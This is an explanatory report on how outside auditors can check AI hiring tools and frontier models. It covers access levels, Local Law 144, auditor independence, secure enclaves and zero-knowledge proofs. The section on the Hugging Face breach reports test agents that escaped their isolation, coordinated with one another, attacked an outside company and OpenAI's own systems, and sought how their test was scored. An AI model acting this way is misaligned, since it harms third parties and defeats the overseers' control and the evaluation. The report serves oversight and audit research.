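| **Manipulated answers** | 1,500 small classifiers | Whether the developer reported the answer to a different input | 1 to 1,400 queries per system | Access |
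| **Lies** | 4 language models | Whether a reply is a lie | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | Access |

The classifiers were simple systems that sorted cases into two classes, such as "interview" and "reject". A neural network processes its input in a series of layers, and those between the input and the output are called hidden layers. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the system's answer. The next level added the raw score or word probabilities behind the answer, and later levels added the hidden layers one by one, starting with the one nearest the output.

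In the fairness task, the researchers measured how far the probe's estimate was from the true gap. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, as long as the probe was reasonably large. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

Access mattered little because the gap is a calculation on outputs:

gap = | average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B |

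An outsider can see everything in this formula. The main limit is the number of cases, because an average based on a few cases can be far off by chance. If an auditor simply subtracts one average from the other, the typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of queries, so it is about five times smaller with 100 queries than with 4. The subtraction takes hardly any computing power. The probe needed more because it did not have the formula and had to learn from other classifiers how a set of answers relates to the gap. The study therefore probably overstates how much computing power a real auditor needs for a measure this simple.

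The second task was to catch a cheating developer. Suppose an auditor submits the sales assistant's CV, which scores 54 with her career break and 61 without it. A dishonest vendor could run the version without the break and report 61. The score would look ordinary to the auditor because the real model produced it, though for a different CV. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with yes-or-no answers. For each input, the simulated developer found a similar input that got the opposite answer with about the same confidence, and reported that answer instead.

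A probe given only the answers did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.50, however much data or computing power it had. Adding the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the one nearest the input added another 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer works directly on the input, so it probably keeps traces of the model's actual input that later layers have discarded. These gains bring the average to only about 0.7, so detection with inside access was possible but unreliable.

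An outside auditor could also resubmit the same CVs through an ordinary customer's account and compare the scores, an option this task leaves out. The comparison would expose a vendor that cheats only when it knows an auditor is watching.

For the third task, the researchers used transcripts in which four language models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, judged whether statements were true. In each transcript, a system prompt told the model to answer truthfully or to deceive. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each layer further from the output added 0.01 or less. A probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

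### Trading one resource for another

If two combinations of resources produce equally good audits, an auditor can swap one for the other. Goyal and colleagues call the terms of this swap an "exchange rate". In the lie-detection task, a probe with 3,000 transcripts but no access to hidden layers had an AUROC of 0.90, while one with only 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer had 0.92. Access to one layer therefore helped more than having thirty times as much data. The best result, an AUROC of 0.98, came from combining 3,000 transcripts with access to one hidden layer.

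The rates in the other two tasks were very different. In the fairness task, an auditor denied inside access could compensate with more queries, but in the manipulation task, an auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers could not compensate at all.

This gives auditors room to negotiate. A vendor that won't open its model to a fairness auditor could offer more test submissions instead, and the auditor might lose little by accepting. But the same offer would be almost useless to an auditor who suspected the vendor of faking its answers.

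How much full access helps, and whether extra data can replace it, also depends on the model. Using only the text of the replies, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.91 on Google's Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral's model. Full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral's model, which was also the only one where extra data could make up for missing hidden layers. If a vendor won't say which model it uses, the employer can't know which of these results applies.

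These were simulations, and a real audit would be harder. Training the fairness probe required 1,155 practice systems with known gaps, which no auditor has. The classifiers in the first two tasks took only five inputs each and learned from invented data, whereas a CV contains far more information. Some of the reported results are the best of 64 runs, chosen by their scores on the test itself, so they overstate what an auditor could expect. However, a better method than the probe might achieve more with the same resources.

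The lie detectors also performed much worse on lies they had not been trained on. With the most data and full access, their average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie, in which a model picks a different answer because the user seems to intend harm, two of the detectors did no better than guessing. Extra training data made the detectors slightly worse, on average, at detecting new lies. An auditor with generous access could therefore be confident in a wrong conclusion.

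For measuring a simple gap between groups, the results support Google's claim that outputs are enough, but for detecting manipulation and lies, they support Casper and his co-authors' argument for deeper access. The results don't cover the rest of that argument, because Goyal and colleagues did not test access to training data or documents, or further training of the model.

### New York City's audit law

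If fairness audits need data more than access to the model, a law that requires only simple statistics should work fairly well. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, is such a law. It bars employers from using an automated tool to make or substantially assist hiring decisions unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, which doesn't require examining the model itself. The employer must publish a summary and tell applicants in the city about the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a very poor ratio can keep using the tool, although doing so may break discrimination law.

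The employer is responsible for having the tool audited, but the vendor can commission one audit and share it with all its customers. The auditor cannot have helped build or use the tool, and cannot have a financial interest in the vendor or employer. Whoever commissions the audit still chooses the auditor and pays the fee.

The city's rules normally require audits to use data from real applicants. An employer can rely on an audit based on other employers' data if it also contributed its own data or has never used the tool. If there are too few real applicants for a meaningful result, the auditor can use test data and explain why.

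For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers, and the students found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Some of the other employers may not have used automated hiring tools. Others may have decided that the law did not apply to them, because it covers a score only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters also read CVs can easily decide that it does none of these things. An outsider who finds no report therefore cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law, and Wright and his colleagues call this "null compliance".

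New York City has done little to check whether companies comply with its law on hiring tools. In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's consumer and worker protection department had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The city's helpline also misdirected three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools.

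Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and found that auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors. New York City's law requires a statistic that can be calculated without access to a system's inner workings, but auditors still struggled to get the figures they needed to calculate it. Some vendors can avoid the audit altogether. Dayforce, for example, shows no grades for applicants who live in the city.

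### One audit for many buyers

An accurate audit of a vendor's product can still provide little information about one employer's use of it. For a tool that gives scores, Local Law 144 requires the auditor to count how many people in each group score above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. The employer in the example had an impact ratio of 0.77 at its own cut-off. Suppose 320 of its 600 applicants in group A (53%) and 180 of its 400 in group B (45%) scored above the median, which gives a ratio of 0.84. The employer could then publish a ratio above the four-fifths threshold even though the ratio for its actual shortlist was below it. This can easily happen because a small difference in average scores usually lowers the ratio more when the cut-off is near the top of the ranking.

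Combining data from several employers can also hide a problem. Suppose a vendor has ten customers, each with 600 applicants from group A and 400 from group B. The tool selects 30% of group A at every customer, but it selects 27% of group B at nine customers and only 15% at the tenth. Across all ten, it selects 25.8% of group B, so the combined ratio of selection rates is 0.86, which looks acceptable. The ratio at the tenth customer is 0.50, perhaps because that customer has an unusual cut-off or unusual jobs, but the combined audit doesn't show this.

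Pooled data are still valuable, because most employers have too few applicants to reach a clear answer alone. Pooling also helps with small groups. A group that makes up 2% of applicants has 20 members at this employer but 1,000 across fifty employers of the same size. (The city lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, even if the pool contains thousands of its members.)

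An auditor could publish figures for all customers combined and privately give each customer its own figures, calculated at the cut-off that customer uses. The combined figures would show whether the tool tends to favour one demographic group, and the private ones would show whether a particular employer has reason for concern. The vendor already has the scores, so this would take little extra work if employers supplied each applicant's group.

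Neither set of figures would show the career-break penalty directly. Local Law 144 doesn't require auditors to test for such a penalty, and it doesn't cover age or disability. If the penalty fell mostly on women, it would lower their ratio, but many other things could lower it too.

### Seven questions about the Hugging Face breach

Local Law 144 at least specifies the question an auditor must answer. When no law does, the company being examined can negotiate the question, as OpenAI did after one of the most serious AI incidents of 2026.

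That July, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit flaws in software. It had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, mainly to look for clues about how OpenAI scored the test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. They took no payment from OpenAI.

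The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. According to METR (2026), six were close to ones it had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. That was a fair question, since an estimated 30% to 40% of the test's targets were impossible to exploit in the required way. It was also the one most likely to shift some of the blame away from the model.

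The agreement excluded the questions of whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's remedies would prevent a repeat. It also excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. A company deciding whether to keep buying from OpenAI would probably have wanted answers on these points most.

Within that scope, OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning and free computing credits, of which they used roughly $400,000 worth. It also let them interview nine researchers in some depth. But they could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers, and they had to request data from OpenAI because they could not search it themselves.

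This restriction affected the results. OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. On their first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected. On the third, OpenAI added an overlapping set of 1,196, chosen by a simpler search. METR reports that each return visit led the investigators to expand and revise their report significantly. If they had stopped after two days, they would have published a less complete report without knowing how much was missing.

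The investigators also relied on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for much of the analysis, because the transcripts were too long for three people to read. About 5% of the attacking agents were copies of that model. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have caught any.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from cases they note. They consider the exercise an excellent precedent, and it produced a detailed and unflattering account. Goyal and colleagues point out that the incident did not even trigger mandatory reporting under California's law on frontier AI, so the investigation depended on OpenAI's willingness. The next company with such an incident could offer less or refuse altogether.

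According to The Decoder, METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Investigators would have to run all the models involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, see complete transcripts and interview staff.

A vendor of hiring software could invite an auditor to compare how the software treats men and women, leave career breaks outside the scope, and advertise the result as an independent bias audit. The report might be accurate, but it would not show whether the software penalizes applicants who have taken career breaks.

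### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Some of the best evidence on auditors' independence comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories traditionally chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors to a random half of the factories in their experiment, paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and repeated some of the measurements as a check. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. An AI audit is also harder to check than a reading from a chimney, because two honest auditors may disagree about what to measure.

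Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied audits in fields such as finance and health, and propose a comparable separation for AI in *Outsider Oversight*. An oversight body would accredit auditors and help them get access, so that they depended less on the companies they examined. According to Casper and colleagues, Raji's group found AI audits weak in scope, independence, access, professionalism and public disclosure. Accreditation mainly helps with professionalism. The body would also need power over scope and access, or a well-qualified auditor could still be limited to seven agreed questions.

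Another approach is to reward companies for accepting verification. California's Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI systems. Certification would give a developer a defence against some lawsuits over harm. Vendors would have a strong reason to seek certification, but also to look for the least demanding certifier. The defence could also make it harder for an injured person, or a buyer who shares the blame, to recover anything from the vendor.

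The most ambitious recent proposals concern developers of the largest models, which have begun to accept "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and other specialists, calls for evaluators to have the same access as the company's own senior risk staff. It says the company should not own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or tie their pay to their findings. It also calls for protection against retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report.

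The first programmes give auditors less access than they need. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced a pilot with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that the assessors had very narrow scopes. She added that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak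 to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

The terms differ mainly in who has the last word:

| Scheme | Who chooses the auditor | What the auditor can see | Who controls what becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Local Law 144** | Employer or vendor | Scores or selections, and each applicant's group | Employer, which must post a summary |
| **Hugging Face investigation** | Agreement between OpenAI and the investigators | Transcripts OpenAI supplied; staff interviews | OpenAI could remove most non-public information |
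| **OpenAI's pilot** | OpenAI | Some internal models, training processes and employees | Assessors, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| **AI Evaluator Forum's conditions** | Developer, from independent organisations | What comparable senior employees can see | Evaluators, after a time-limited removal of sensitive details |

In all three schemes for large developers, the developer has at least a say in choosing the evaluator. The forum's standard, AEF-1, covers independence in more detail. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises it for overlooking evaluators' recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor of the company they examine, but doesn't clearly forbid a competitor from controlling them. Stricter rules could close these gaps. Bak-Coleman's objection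 about future access is harder to answer, because evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to be lenient, even if they disclose their interests. A central body could remove that reason by assigning evaluators, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

Most buyers need something more modest than a team inside a leading AI laboratory. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) offers a method that an outside professional could use on an ordinary product. The paper borrows from accountancy to distinguish assurance from auditing. It defines an audit as a check of a system's results for violations, usually after release. Assurance also examines how people built and use the system, can begin earlier and aims to improve it.

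Their prototype has four parts: a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage, interview questions for each group of people involved, a rubric of good practice, and a template for the final report. The interviews include the people who deploy the system and those it affects, so an assessor might learn about the employer's cut-off, which an audit of the vendor's product would miss. The chart could reveal a duty that the vendor and the employer each thought belonged to the other.

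The researchers tried the method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's system for allocating housing help. They also interviewed six experts about the method. They found early signs that it was usable and could identify problems. But they applied it themselves, so the trials don't show how well someone outside the team could use it. For a purchased tool, the vendor's developers would also have to agree to be interviewed.

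### What vendors fear

Vendors' main objection to deep access is that auditors may reveal trade secrets, deliberately or not. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the negotiations, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish, although leaders of both companies had publicly endorsed editorial independence. The companies worried that evaluators could carry information to rivals. Proposed safeguards included having the company's employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

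These safeguards could weaken the audits. Employees may say less to an evaluator when a colleague is watching. An evaluator who can work for only one developer at a time also has more to lose if that developer ends the arrangement.

The worry about secrets is reasonable, because a model can be worth billions and a few pages of notes might help a competitor. But vendors already take some of this risk when they sell access to customers. Goyal and colleagues note that researchers have worked out characteristics of commercial models and extracted training data from them using only the access customers have. To address the remaining risk, Casper and his co-authors propose technical, physical and legal safeguards, such as letting auditors test a model in a protected environment where they cannot copy it.

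Removing trade secrets before publication solves only part of the problem. Reuters reports that information the companies regard as valuable intellectual property can also be what outsiders need to judge a model's risk. For example, if a vendor removes the weight its ranking tool gives to career breaks because that weight is a trade secret, it also removes the finding that the tool penalises them. The time limit suggested by the AI Evaluator Forum would at least force a decision. An accredited auditor could also publish the finding and show the exact weight only to a regulator.

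OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations. That is a good reason to let companies experiment with different terms, but it doesn't justify leaving the choice of terms to them. Local Law 144 did set a standard, and its weaknesses were in the exemptions, the supply of data and the enforcement.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) disputes some developers' claim that testing a finished product is enough. It argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells evaluations, so it has an interest in more of them, but the main attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, which supports its argument. The argument is weaker for a hiring tool, which does most of its damage after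 an employer starts using it.

### Reading a vendor's audit report

An employer will usually meet all this in the form of a PDF from the vendor's sales team. Casper and his co-authors conclude that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing what access the auditor had and which methods the auditor used. If the report leaves these out, the employer should ask for them, along with a few other things:

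- **Which version did the auditor examine, and when?** The vendor may have updated the tool since.
- **Whose applicants were in the data?** Results from warehouse jobs may not hold for supervisors.
- **Which cut-off did the auditor use?** If it was the median, the employer still has to check its own.
- **Who wrote the questions, and what did the vendor exclude?** A short list of exclusions can be more informative than the findings.
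- **Did the vendor see the test cases beforehand or remove anything from the report?** Either would make a good result less convincing.

A vendor that commissioned a serious audit will already have the answers and can provide them with almost no effort. If a vendor refuses, the employer should treat the report as advertising and rely on its own tests.

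## Escrowed evaluation and secure testing environments

In escrowed evaluation, a neutral party or a protected computer holds both the model and the test data, so that neither the vendor nor the tester sees the other's secrets. Otherwise, an employer testing a hosted tool shows the vendor its applicants' details, and the vendor could tune the tool to pass. An auditor who looks inside the model may also expose the vendor's secrets.

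### Software escrow

Many buyers already know software escrow, an older service in which a vendor deposits its source code with an agent, who gives it to the customer if the vendor goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. This protects the customer's ability to keep working, but it does not involve testing. For a hosted AI tool, the vendor would also have to deposit the model's weights, settings and operating instructions, and update the deposit with every release.

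Some escrow agents will check, for a fee, that a deposit is complete and compiles into working software. They do not check whether the software ranks applicants fairly, and the employer learns nothing about the tool unless the vendor fails. An employer that can read its 1,000 applications a year by hand has little reason to pay for this, much less than a bank whose lending depends on a purchased model.

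### A neutral custodian

In custodial evaluation, a neutral body receives the model from the vendor and a secret test set from the buyer or auditor, runs the test, and reports only the results. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, list such an intermediary among the ways to protect both sides. They argue that earlier proposals mostly protected the vendor and neglected the evaluator.

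*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) compares the danger of a vendor gaming a test to the Volkswagen scandal. The carmaker's software recognised the official emissions test from details such as the position of the steering wheel, and changed how the engine ran. An AI vendor could cheat more easily, since it runs the model itself and usually knows when a test is taking place. Test questions can also leak by accident. The paper cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of the 31 language models examined.

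Secret tests face two reasonable objections. A vendor's engineers know their model best, and Anthropic's staff said after one outside audit that they could have helped the auditors find more if they had known the methods. Secrecy also makes a bad test harder to criticise. Bucknall and colleagues would answer the first objection by giving evaluators more information about the model, and the second by having an official body accredit evaluators. A custodian could also publish each test set after retiring it, so that a vendor whose tool failed could see whether the test was fair.

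A custodian can use existing technology, but it needs expertise, strong security and the trust of both sides. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) says that in many cases no such body exists. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) adds that outside studies have typically needed long legal agreements, a secure building or tight limits on the questions asked. These arrangements would not be worthwhile for one customer paying $20,000 a year, but a custodian could run one test for many customers.

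### The Huawei centre

The UK has tried something similar with telephone equipment. In 2010 the Chinese manufacturer Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to let the UK examine equipment its phone companies were buying. Huawei owned and funded the centre, but the staff held British security clearances and could read Huawei's source code, which few technology buyers can do. From 2014 a board chaired by a senior British security official oversaw their work.

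Even so, the board concluded in 2018 that it could give only limited assurance about the risks, partly because the inspectors could not match the code they read to the product in use. Equipment runs machine code, which a program called a compiler produces from source code. Compiling the same source twice can produce different files, for instance because the compiler inserts the date. Huawei's process was complicated and hard to repeat, so inspectors who compiled the source themselves could not confirm that it produced the software running in British networks. The product could therefore have flaws that were not in the source code they inspected.

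By 2018, after considerable effort, Huawei and the centre had produced a matching file for only one of the four products in a pilot. The board repeated its warning the next year and criticised the quality of Huawei's engineering. In 2020 the government ordered phone companies to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027 because of US sanctions on Huawei's chip supply, not because of anything the centre had found.

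An inspector who examined the ranking tool's weights would face the same difficulty, because the employer's scores might come from different weights. A file of weights is easy to identify by its hash, a short code that in practice changes completely if anyone alters the file at all. But it is hard to prove that this file produces the employer's scores.

### Inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that keeps its memory encrypted, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Remote attestation is a signed report from the chip that identifies the software in the enclave. Trask, Messing and their co-authors describe how a vendor and an evaluator can use the two together:

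1. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which uses them to create a signing key. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. One side rents a computer with such a chip and starts the enclave. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it. The chip creates a new key to encrypt the memory, and destroys the key when the enclave stops.
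3. The computer calculates a hash of each layer of software as it loads, and the chip signs the list of hashes.
4. Each side asks for the signed report and supplies a random number that the report must include, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. It then compares the hashes with the ones it expects. If the software is public and always compiles to the same file, anyone can work out the right hashes. Huawei's inspectors lacked software that compiled this reliably.
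5. The vendor sends in its encrypted model and the evaluator its encrypted test. Each side reviews the other's code for anything that could carry data out. It can keep parts of its own code hidden if the enclave confirms that those parts use only approved operations, such as multiplication, that cannot send data anywhere.
6. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

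The attestation proves that a particular program ran on a genuine chip, but not that the program measured the right thing. Both sides still have to trust the manufacturer and believe that it will not conspire with the company that owns the computer. They also have to trust that the software has no security holes. Researchers have broken several kinds of enclave. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) suggests repeating a test on different manufacturers' chips so that people can choose which result to believe. This would make the results more trustworthy but the secrets less safe, because breaking the security of any one chip could leak them.

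### From GPT-2 to Gemini

OpenMined, a non-profit organisation that builds software for such tests, ran a small trial in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the trial took 28 minutes, of which moving the files and running the test took only 71 seconds. People spent the rest agreeing on what to run, although everyone was on the same call. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public data set, so neither side had a secret to protect.

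Schnabl and colleagues ran a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) in an Amazon enclave, using 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. The enclave could not use a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that normally runs large models. It produced fewer than 2 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU, and each token cost about 48 times as much. They also had to compress the model to fit it in the enclave. On one test, the compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly and the full model 58.9%, so they were testing a slightly worse model than the one a customer might use.

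Newer GPUs have built-in enclaves, which removes most of this slowdown. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a test by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, of GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters. Running the model on eight GPUs took 6.7% longer with enclaves than without. With a tool that let evaluators record the model's internal activity, the enclaves added 33.4% to the running time, mostly because the tool could not use a shortcut that normally speeds up the model. McCann-Sayles and Verma published these figures on the blog of Tinfoil, which sells enclave services.

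Auditors especially want this inside access when they suspect manipulation, and a vendor might grant it more readily if the weights stay in an enclave. But the model's internal values could still help someone copy it, so *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard set of permitted measurements and a checkpoint that limits what leaves the enclave.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first test of an AI model in which the developer and the evaluator each kept material secret from the other (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI, an institute that studies AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on subjects such as weapons and self-harm, using prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that produces standard AI tests. No model had ever processed these prompts. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a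 second test with its own prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see Gemini's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the protection was weaker than the design allows. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all of the code, because rewriting Gemini's software to use only public components would have taken too much work. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its hash. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation, so Google was helping to vouch for a computer it had supplied to test its own model. An employer should ask for the computer to be supplied by a cloud company that has no stake in the result.

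Trask and his co-authors think computing is no longer the main obstacle, because legal agreements and code review take longer. They hope standard procedures will eventually make checking an enclave as easy as looking for the padlock in a web browser. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that could inform voluntary standards.

### Proving a score mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof replaces trust in a chip with mathematics. It lets a vendor prove that a hidden model produced a certain result without revealing the model. For a test of the ranking tool, it would work like this:

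1. The vendor publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. If it later uses different weights, the proof will fail.
2. The employer supplies the test applications and the formula for the result, such as an impact ratio.
3. The vendor runs the model and records the calculation as a very large set of equations.
4. The vendor produces a proof that the committed weights and the employer's applications satisfy all the equations and give the stated result.
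5. The employer checks the proof, which anyone can do without the weights.

The check relies on random questions that a false calculation would almost certainly fail. A language model consists mostly of multiplications of large tables of numbers. Suppose a vendor claims that multiplying table A by table B gives table C. Instead of repeating the multiplication, a checker can choose a random column of numbers r and test whether

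A × (B × r) = C × r

For tables with 5,000 rows and columns, checking the product this way takes about 75 million multiplications, while recomputing it takes 125 billion. If the checker uses arithmetic that wraps around at a prime of about two billion, a wrong C has at most about one chance in two billion of passing. A zero-knowledge proof applies related checks to hidden numbers, using random choices the vendor cannot predict.

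The first such audits covered small models. In 2024, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues presented a method for proving that a vendor had trained a model on a particular hidden data set, and then proving further facts about it. Costs started at $10 for a simple recommender system, which may be the closest of their examples to a ranking tool, and $108 for an image classifier. The method hid the model's weights but revealed its architecture. South, Camuto and colleagues showed in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) how to prove that a model with hidden weights had reached a stated accuracy or fairness score.

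Proofs for large language models took longer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for an older method, zkLLM, on one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. As late as April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) called such proofs "computationally prohibitive" for models with tens of billions of parameters.

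Anthropic's FlashProve has since proved results from a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with 400.7 billion parameters, while keeping the weights hidden. A single proof covers one token of output after 1,024 tokens of input. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a rival method, reports that the proof takes 58.8 seconds to produce on one GPU and about 21 seconds to check. FlashProve is faster in batches, at about 111 input tokens per second, according to Solberg (2026), in *Sable*. At that rate, proving the scores of 2,000 applications would take about five hours if each application fitted into 1,024 tokens and each score were a single token.

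Solberg's own system, Sable, proves whole answers rather than single tokens. It takes 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters. But it is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a model's weights. Ten employers with 2,000 applications each would reach that number, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

These proofs hide the model from the employer, but the vendor still sees the applications because it has to run the model on them. Bucknall and colleagues make this criticism of both 2024 methods. Because the vendor commits to its weights first, it can't tune that version to the test, but it could tune the next one. The employer would therefore need new applications for each test and would hand over personal data every time.

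An enclave is the better choice when both sides have secrets. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits in which people want to trust only cryptography and recheck the evidence later.

| | What it establishes | Whom one must trust | Cost | Largest model demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Software escrow** | The buyer can get the code if the vendor fails | Escrow agent | Agent's fees | None, since it involves no test |
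| **Neutral custodian** | The custodian says this model got this result | Custodian | Expert staff, secure premises and legal work | Whatever the custodian can run |
| **Secure enclave** | This software ran on a genuine chip and gave this result | Chip manufacturer, and the software in the enclave | About 7% more computing time for a large model, plus legal work and code review | 744 billion parameters |
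| **Zero-knowledge proof** | The committed model gave this result | The mathematics and the program that checks the proof | About a minute of GPU time per token, less in batches | 400.7 billion parameters |

### Testing 2,000 applications

Suppose the employer has kept two years of applications, 2,000 in all, and the vendor agrees to a test in an enclave. They rent the enclave from a cloud company that neither owns. The vendor supplies the ranking model and the code that prepares a CV for scoring. The employer supplies the applications, each applicant's group and a short test program. The employer also publishes a hash of its files before the test, so that the vendor can't later accuse it of choosing the applications to suit the result.

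The employer and the vendor agree that the program will report no figure based on fewer than 20 people and that the employer may run it only twice. Without these limits, the employer could learn a lot about the model by asking thousands of narrow questions, and the vendor could learn about individual applicants from the answers.

The program applies the employer's cut-off of 60, and 360 of the 1,200 applicants in group A pass (30%), compared with 184 of the 800 in group B (23%), so the impact ratio is again 0.77. With twice as many applicants as before, the 95% confidence interval narrows to between 0.66 and 0.89, which still includes 0.8. The enclave can prove that the calculation was not tampered with, but it can't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the sample size.

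Next, the program rescores the 240 applications that include a career break, with the break removed and the total years of experience unchanged. The scores rise by an average of 5 points, and 31 more people pass. The vendor and the employer now both know that the tool penalises career breaks, although the vendor has not seen any CVs and the employer has not seen the formula.

The employer could have got the same figures from an ordinary test account. With the enclave, though, the vendor cannot recognise or keep the test cases, and the result comes with the hash of the model that produced it. These benefits may not justify weeks of legal work for a single small employer. The enclave would make more sense for fifty employers that want to reuse the same secret test on every new version.

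### When the live tool runs another version

The vendor fixes the model, and a second test in the enclave shows that the new version no longer penalizes career breaks. The employer receives a signed report with the new model's hash. But when the employer uses the tool on the vendor's website, it sees only scores, not a hash, so it cannot tell from the site whether the scores come from the version that was tested.

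The report doesn't prove that those scores come from the model that passed. The vendor may not have released the fix yet. Bucknall and colleagues point out that if a vendor's better-behaved version sells less well, the vendor has a motive to submit that version for tests and give customers another. A hash of the weights alone would miss changes to the software around the model, like the ones that made Claude Code worse. A tool that keeps learning, like Dayforce's, would soon differ from the version that passed. In each case, the report would accurately describe a tool that the employer isn't using.

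The employer could ask the vendor to attach the tested version's hash to every score, but without an attestation the vendor could attach that hash to scores from any model. To prove that the live tool is the tested one, the vendor has to run the live tool in an enclave as well. In the system that Schnabl and his co-authors built, the live enclave looks up the audit report, compares the hashes and does not start if they differ. Each answer then carries a signature that links it to the model and its audit result. The employer could keep that signature with the applicant's file and produce it if she later challenged her rejection. The paper on grant evaluation applies the same idea to a system that assesses proposals.

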